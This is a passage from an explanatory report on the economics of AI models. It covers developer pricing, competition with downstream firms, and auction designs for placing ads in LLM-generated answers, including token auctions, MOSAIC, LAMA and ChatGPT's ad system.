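| Each application firm's profit | 0.090 | 0.106 | +18% |

The developer charges almost nothing for fine-tuning to persuade the firms to keep buying it, and recovers part of the loss by charging more for each use. The application firms do better despite competing harder, because they save more on fine-tuning than they lose in markup. Customers do worse despite lower prices, because quality falls so much that each firm sells about 8% less and consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, falls by about 15%.

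In Qian and colleagues' model, rules that make quality easier to compare always help consumers, though they reduce the application firms' profits. Rules that make prices easier to compare help consumers only if computing or data preparation is expensive, and subsidies for computing are worth their cost only if both are relatively cheap. One passage of the paper reverses the last two recommendations, but the formal results support the version here. If computing keeps getting cheaper, price-comparison rules could stop helping consumers and subsidies could become worthwhile.

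The results of both games depend on having only one developer. In Laufer and colleagues' example, an application firm that could earn $30 million by using another developer's model would refuse any deal that gave the original developer more than a third of the revenue, and the original developer's profit would fall from $30 million to $22.5 million. In Qian and colleagues' model, a developer with a close rival could not easily raise its price per use by 25%, because the application firms could leave. Open-weight models make leaving easier, since a firm can fine-tune one itself. Leaving is harder for a firm that has spent heavily on tuning and testing a particular model, so the single-developer results fit existing products better than new ones.

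### Developers that compete with their own customers

Korinek and Vipra's two main concerns are economies of scale and vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production. A developer that also sells applications competes with the firms that buy its tokens. Coding tools are the clearest case, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell both their own tools and the API that independent tools use.

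Independent tools can be at a disadvantage on subscription pricing. According to SemiAnalysis's figures, full use of OpenAI's $200 plan would cost an independent firm up to $14,000 at API prices. If the firm offered the same plan, it would lose money once its subscribers used more than about 1.4% of their allowance on average, while OpenAI would not lose money until they used nearly 6%.

In competition law, a margin squeeze occurs when a dominant supplier leaves too small a gap between its wholesale and retail prices for an equally efficient rival to survive. A complaint against a model developer would be difficult to prove because large buyers negotiate API discounts, independent tools can use several developers' models, and cheap open-weight models now handle much of the routine work. An authority would also have to show that the developer was dominant, which OpenRouter's concentration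 figures cannot establish.

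## Auctions that decide what a model writes

A developer that lets people use its model for free has to recover the cost from someone else, and advertisers are the obvious candidates. Search engines already sell advertising by auction. As Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Online Advertisements with LLMs*, advertisers bid on keywords, and the search engine decides how many slots to show and predicts how often users would click each ad in each slot. It then assigns ads to slots to maximize the sum of each ad's bid times its expected clicks.

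Search ad auctions work because the ad exists before the auction starts, but a language model can write an ad into its answer. Feizi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how a computer's processor and memory interact and gets an answer that ends by praising "Laptop L" from "Brand B". The advertiser cannot know what the mention is worth until the model has written it, and the platform cannot easily predict clicks from past results because the wording differs every time. A clumsy mention also damages the answer, whereas a bad ad beside search results leaves the results intact. If several advertisers want to influence the same text, they also have to share it.

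### The token auction

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) proposed the first auction for this problem in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*. They consider a space set aside for commercial content, such as a panel in a chatbot. A language model can write one advertisement for several bidders, which is more useful than giving the whole space to the highest bidder. In their example, an invented airline and resort share an advertisement for a holiday in Hawaii.

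Each bidder brings its own language model and one bid. The platform then writes the text as follows:

1. It gives the text so far to every bidder's model, and each model returns its probabilities for the next token.
2. It mixes these probabilities into one set, giving more weight to higher bids.
3. It draws a token from the mix, adds it to the text and charges the bidders.
4. It repeats these steps until the text ends.

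The simplest way to mix is a bid-weighted average:

q(token) = (b₁ × p₁(token) + b₂ × p₂(token) + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …)

Here bᵢ is a bidder's bid and pᵢ is the probability its model gives the token. Suppose only two tokens are possible. Bidder A bids 2 and wants probabilities of (0.8, 0.2), while bidder B bids 1 and wants (0.2, 0.8). The first token's probability is (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.6, so the mix is (0.6, 0.4). If A raises its bid to 4, the mix becomes (0.68, 0.32).

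Auction theory usually starts from what each outcome is worth to each bidder, but a language model gives only probabilities. Dütting and colleagues therefore assume very little about bidders' preferences. They assume that a bidder whose model gives (0.6, 0.4) prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), because both differ from the bidder's own probabilities in the same direction and (0.7, 0.3) is closer. They do not assume that the bidder prefers either of these to (0.5, 0.5), which differs in the other direction.

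Dütting and colleagues then set two conditions for a reasonable auction. First, a bidder should pay more if and only if it gets a mix it likes better, since otherwise it could change its bid to get a better text for less money. Second, if one bid gets a bidder a better mix than another bid would, that ranking should not reverse when rivals change their bids. They prove that any auction meeting both conditions is equivalent to one in which raising a bid never moves the mix away from what the bidder wants. The bid-weighted average has this property, which they call monotonicity.

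### What each bidder pays

In an ordinary second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Nobody wins outright in a token auction, because a bid only changes probabilities. Dütting and colleagues solve this by separating the randomness from the bids. Before choosing each token, the platform draws a random number r between 0 and 1. In the example, with B bidding 1, the first token would appear for any r below 0.2 if A bid nothing, and for any r below 0.6 if A bid 2. There are therefore three cases for A:

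- If r is below 0.2, the first token appears whatever A bids, and A pays nothing.
- If r is between 0.2 and 0.6, the first token appears only because of A's bid, and A pays the lowest bid that would have produced it. For r = 0.5, that is 1.
- If r is above 0.6, the second token appears, and A pays nothing.

Averaged over all values of r, A pays 0.26 for this token. The general formula is:

average payment = ½ ∫₀ᵇ ( ‖q(s) − p‖ − ‖q(b) − p‖ ) ds

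Here b is the bid, q(s) is the mix that a bid of s would have produced, p is the mix the bidder wants, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens. The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would make payments negative. The bidder therefore pays according to how much closer its bid brought the mix to p.

Suppose that raising the first token's probability from 0 to 1 is worth 2 to A, that smaller increases are worth proportionately less, and that B still bids 1.

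| A's bid | First token's probability | Value of the change to A | A's average payment | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Bidder A does best by bidding its true value, as does any bidder whose value is proportional to the change in probability. For other bidders, the auction guarantees only that paying more gets them a better mix.

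### Two ways to mix, both taken from training

Dütting and colleagues derive their mixing rules from the way developers train language models. Suppose each bidder's model learned from its own collection of text. If someone pooled the collections, weighted each by its owner's bid and trained a single model on them, that model would ideally predict the bid-weighted average of the bidders' probabilities. The average therefore minimises the usual training loss on the weighted, pooled text, and the auction obtains it without training a new model.

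Their other rule imitates reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage in which developers adjust a model to earn higher scores from a reward function. If the bidders start from the same model and differ only in their rewards, training on the bid-weighted average of those rewards averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

log q(token) = (b₁ × log p₁(token) + b₂ × log p₂(token) + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …) + constant

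In the two-token example, this log-linear rule gives the first token a probability of 0.61 when A bids 2 and 0.70 when A bids 4, close to the linear results. With three tokens, the rule can fail to be monotone. Suppose one bidder wants probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the other wants (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Both want 0.5 for the first token, but equal bids give it 0.56. A bidder that raises its bid from zero to match its rival's therefore moves that token's probability away from what both want. The second-price payments rely on monotonicity, so they no longer work.

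The linear rule also takes less computation, because the platform can pick one bidder at random, with probability proportional to its bid, and draw the next token from that bidder's model alone. But it still has to query every bidder's model to calculate the payments.

### The Hawaii demonstration

Dütting and colleagues tried both rules on a version of Google's Bard model that let them read its token probabilities. They used the same model with a different prompt for each bidder, instead of training separate models. The prompts asked for a one-sentence advertisement for a flight with Alpha Airlines or a holiday at Beta Resort, both invented.

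As Alpha's share of the total bids fell from 100% to zero, the text went from naming only Alpha, to naming both brands, to naming only Beta. Both names appeared when Alpha's share was between 40% and 75% under the linear rule, but only at 45% and 50% under the log-linear rule. When the bidders were competing hotels, Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel, the texts named one or the other, as the hotels would want.

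The demonstration shows that mixing probabilities token by token can produce fluent text, which was not obvious beforehand. It also produced some serious errors. When bids were nearly equal, text generated under the linear rule included the made-up names "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel". Several texts included offers that the prompts never mentioned, such as 20% off all flights or a fourth night free, and an advertiser might have to honour them or answer for a false claim. Dütting and colleagues expect further training to fix the brand names. They printed only one text for each setting, did not include a user's question for the text to answer, and did not measure quality, so the demonstration gives little evidence of how often such errors occur.

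### Auctions for retrieved passages

Later designs give bidders less control over individual words. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) builds on retrieval, the common practice of finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's prompt. The platform retrieves ads in the same way and holds an auction for each segment of the answer, such as a sentence or paragraph. It adds the winning ad to the prompt before the model writes that segment.

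To make an ad's chance of winning proportional to its bid times its relevance, the platform multiplies that product by a random factor for each ad and picks the ad with the highest result. For each click, it charges the winner the lowest bid that would still have won. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that an advertiser can do no better than bid what a click is worth to it, if relevance is proportional to the chance of a click.

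In their main test, a user asks for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four invented advertisers compete.

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance | Chance of winning a segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookHaven | 3 | 0.87 | 2.61 | 54% |
| Velora | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 22% |
| MassMart | 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 13% |
| EspressoEdge | 2 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 11% |

Under the pricing formula, BookHaven pays an average of about 1.12 per click when it wins. The formula closely resembles the token auction's. Under the token auction's linear rule, bids decide whose model writes the next token, and here they decide whose ad goes into the next segment.

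Over 500 runs, separate auctions for three sentences earned 37% of the highest possible revenue. A single auction that chose three ads for the whole passage earned 24%, but its text was closer to the answer the model gave without ads (a similarity of 0.715, compared with 0.700). Hajiaghayi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between revenue and quality, but the gain in similarity is small, and the texts they print are awkward under both designs. One, for example, recommends *The Help* for the social issues "that users of BrainChips technology tackle every day".

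The auction must also put an ad in every segment, however poor the match. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) removes this requirement by letting ordinary content compete with the ads, so a segment can have no ad. The relevance scores may also be a poor guide to commercial value, so *LERA* (2026) does a rough first search and then uses a language model to estimate how well each ad fits.

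### Auctions for space in a summary

*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024) separates the auction from the writing almost completely. The auction gives each ad a prominence, such as a share of the available words, and a language model writes a summary to match. The incentives work if a higher bid never reduces an ad's prominence, more prominence brings more clicks, and the platform predicts those clicks correctly on average.

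The worked example assumes that clicks rise with an ad's share of the words raised to a power β between 0 and 1. The most valuable allocation then gives each ad a share proportional to its expected value (bid times predicted clicks, adjusted for position) raised to the power 1/(1 − β). If β is 0.5, an ad worth twice as much gets four times as many words.

For example, three golf advertisers competed for 60 words, and each later position got 10% fewer clicks. When their ads had nearly equal values of 0.645, 0.641 and 0.617, the auction gave them 25, 20 and 15 words. When the values were 0.764, 0.710 and 0.113, it gave them 35, 25 and none.

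Dubey and colleagues tested the design on 1,000 queries, with advertisements written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The design created more value than either giving every ad the same length or showing full ads until the space ran out. Its advantage shrank as the space grew, because most full ads then fitted. The researchers calculated clicks from a formula instead of observing users. The formula had the same β they had used to choose the auction's allocation rule, so the test favoured their design. In practice, a platform would have to estimate β from users' behaviour.

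### Auctions between whole answers

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, let the advertisers judge complete answers. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, generates several candidate answers and asks each advertiser what every candidate is worth to it. It then picks one at random. If the candidates come from the platform's ordinary model, each one's chance is proportional to:

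exp(total value to advertisers / τ)

The platform sets τ, and a higher value keeps the answer closer to what users would otherwise get. If a different model wrote the candidates, the formula also corrects for that.

Suppose two candidate answers are equally likely without advertising, and only one mentions the advertiser, which values the mention at 1.1. The mechanism picks that answer 75% of the time if τ is 1, because exp(1.1) is about 3, and 63% of the time if τ is 2. With τ at 1, the advertiser's expected value is 0.83 and it pays 0.13 on average. Soumalias and colleagues' utility formula implies that this payment is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the advertiser's participation changed the probabilities. A lone advertiser therefore pays something, whereas it would pay nothing in a second-price auction without a minimum price.

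The researchers tested MOSAIC with Meta's Llama-2-7b on 50 user queries, running each 25 times, with two advertisers per query. When the ordinary model wrote the candidate replies, it almost never mentioned the brands, so the advertisers had little to choose between. Giving the model a short description of each advertiser fixed this. Four candidates written with the descriptions matched the ideal result better than 20 written without them, and 20 written with them came close to the researchers' estimate of the best possible result.

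MOSAIC takes more computation than the token auction. By Soumalias and colleagues' formulas, a 200-token answer with three advertisers needs 600 model runs in a token auction and 4,080 in MOSAIC with 20 candidates. But they measured MOSAIC's computing time at only about five times that of an ordinary query, presumably because computers can process the candidates together.

### What a bidder has to know

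Soumalias and colleagues criticise the token auction on three grounds. An advertiser could pay for the words "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for the token that names the airline. Its total payment grows with the length of the text, and it could misrepresent its model.

Advertisers pay only for words to which their models assign different probabilities, which weakens the criticism about length. If all the models give the same probabilities for the next token, no bid can change the mix, so nobody pays. The problem with the brand name is real, because a bid stays the same throughout the text, while one word may be worth more to the airline than all the others together. Under the linear rule, an advertiser with two thirds of the bids would still lose that word to a rival about a third of the time.

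Dütting and colleagues assume that bidders reveal their models truthfully, because they think it implausible that a bidder could usefully manipulate token probabilities. But manipulation is easy in the two-token example. A wants (0.8, 0.2), but if it submits a model that gives (1, 0) and cuts its bid from 2 to 1, the mix is still (0.6, 0.4) and A's average payment falls from 0.26 to 0.15. In a real text, A would have to exaggerate across thousands of possible tokens, but a prompt such as "always mention the brand" might achieve much of this. MOSAIC is safer here because advertisers gain nothing by misreporting their values for whole answers.

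Advertisers may not know what they want one token at a time. In *Token-Level Advertising*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return to token-level bidding with an auction called LAMA, which requires an estimate of how each possible next token would change the final answer's value to each advertiser. They think most advertisers can't make this estimate, so the platform trains a model to do it for them.

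LAMA keeps a running probability that each advertiser will win. For each token, it uses those probabilities to pick an advertiser at random, then draws the token from a version of the model tailored to that advertiser and updates the probabilities. If two advertisers each have a 50% chance of winning, and the chosen token had a probability of 0.6 under the first advertiser's version and 0.2 under the second's, the first advertiser's chance rises to 75%. The text therefore gradually becomes tailored to one advertiser. At the end, LAMA draws a single winner, which gets a link, and only the winner pays. If the estimates are exact, the winner never pays more than the result is worth to it, which solves the problem of the missing brand name.

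Liu and colleagues compared LAMA with other designs on search queries about exercise, holidays and cars, with three advertisers for each subject.

| Design | Advertising value minus a penalty for changing the answer | Revenue | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer, then auction | 0.356 | 0.288 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary answer edited to include an ad, then auction | 0.177 | 0.249 | 66.5 |
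| Auction between advertisers' preferred answers | 0.508 | 0.750 | 65.6 |
| MOSAIC | 0.439 | 0.527 | 60.4 |
| LAMA | 0.521 | 0.831 | 66.5 |

LAMA earned about 11% more revenue than the next best design, with no measurable loss of quality. However, the advertisers' values came from a prediction model, not from real clicks or purchases. The platform would also estimate the values that determine its own revenue, and advertisers would have difficulty checking those estimates, as customers do with hidden token counts in metered billing.

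### Whether the answer stays useful

None of these experiments measured whether users still trusted the answers. Hajiaghayi and colleagues measured similarity to the ad-free text, but a misleading sentence can be very similar to an honest one. MOSAIC and LAMA limit how far the probabilities can move, which has the same weakness because changing one word can make a fair comparison false.

Liu and colleagues' quality score is broader, but it includes how natural and accurate the advertising is. The ordinary answers scored about 12 points lower than the edited ones, probably because they contained little or no advertising. The score is therefore useful for comparing ways of advertising, but not for judging whether users would be better off without any.

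Feizi and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the platform predicts users' satisfaction with each version of the answer and considers it alongside bids and clicks when choosing the winner. The platform would still have to learn what satisfies users, and a user who doesn't know that an advertiser influenced a recommendation may be satisfied with it. Such hidden influence matters less in Dütting and colleagues' original setting, where the whole space is for advertising, than in an answer that the user takes to be impartial.

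### How ChatGPT sells advertising

OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT in a much more conventional way. Advertisers in 63 countries can bid per click or per thousand views, according to Torossian's *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). They can also buy through two outside advertising platforms, where they upload their ads and set bids and spending limits. OpenAI decides which of these ads to show and where (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels*, 2026).

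*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom model that works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation before the auction for sponsored placements. Using this model instead of the keywords of search advertising addresses Feizi and colleagues' point that a long conversation is hard to reduce to a few words. Advertisers still bid to place ads they have already made, and their bids affect which ad appears but don't affect how ChatGPT words its answer.

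Even this simpler product is hard for advertisers to value. Six months after the ads began, a click cost between $3 and $22, and OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the gap (Osmundson, 2026, *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads*). One known account later paid $1.72 per click, but Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google's ads. If advertisers misjudge the value of a click this badly, they are unlikely to know what a slightly higher probability of a particular word is worth. Some may also be overpaying deliberately to learn about a new medium.

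OpenAI is also taking over more of the bidding. It told advertisers that their bidding options would change from 9 November (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options*). Average cost targets are replacing two kinds of manual maximum bid (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets*). The change moves OpenAI towards LAMA's arrangement, in which the platform works out the bids. It also weakens advertisers' incentive to bid truthfully. In a second-price auction, an advertiser can safely bid the full value of a click to it, but an average cost target directly affects what it pays, so it has reason to set the target below that value.

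Advertisers and the platform can both count clicks, but only the platform could easily tell how much a bid had changed an answer. Dütting and colleagues' payment rule partly solves this problem, because an advertiser that knew the random number behind each token could work out what a lower bid would have produced. However, it would also need its rivals' bids and models, which they would not want to share. Token auctions therefore seem most practical for writing the ad itself, where an airline and a resort could share one placement and users would know they were reading an advertisement.
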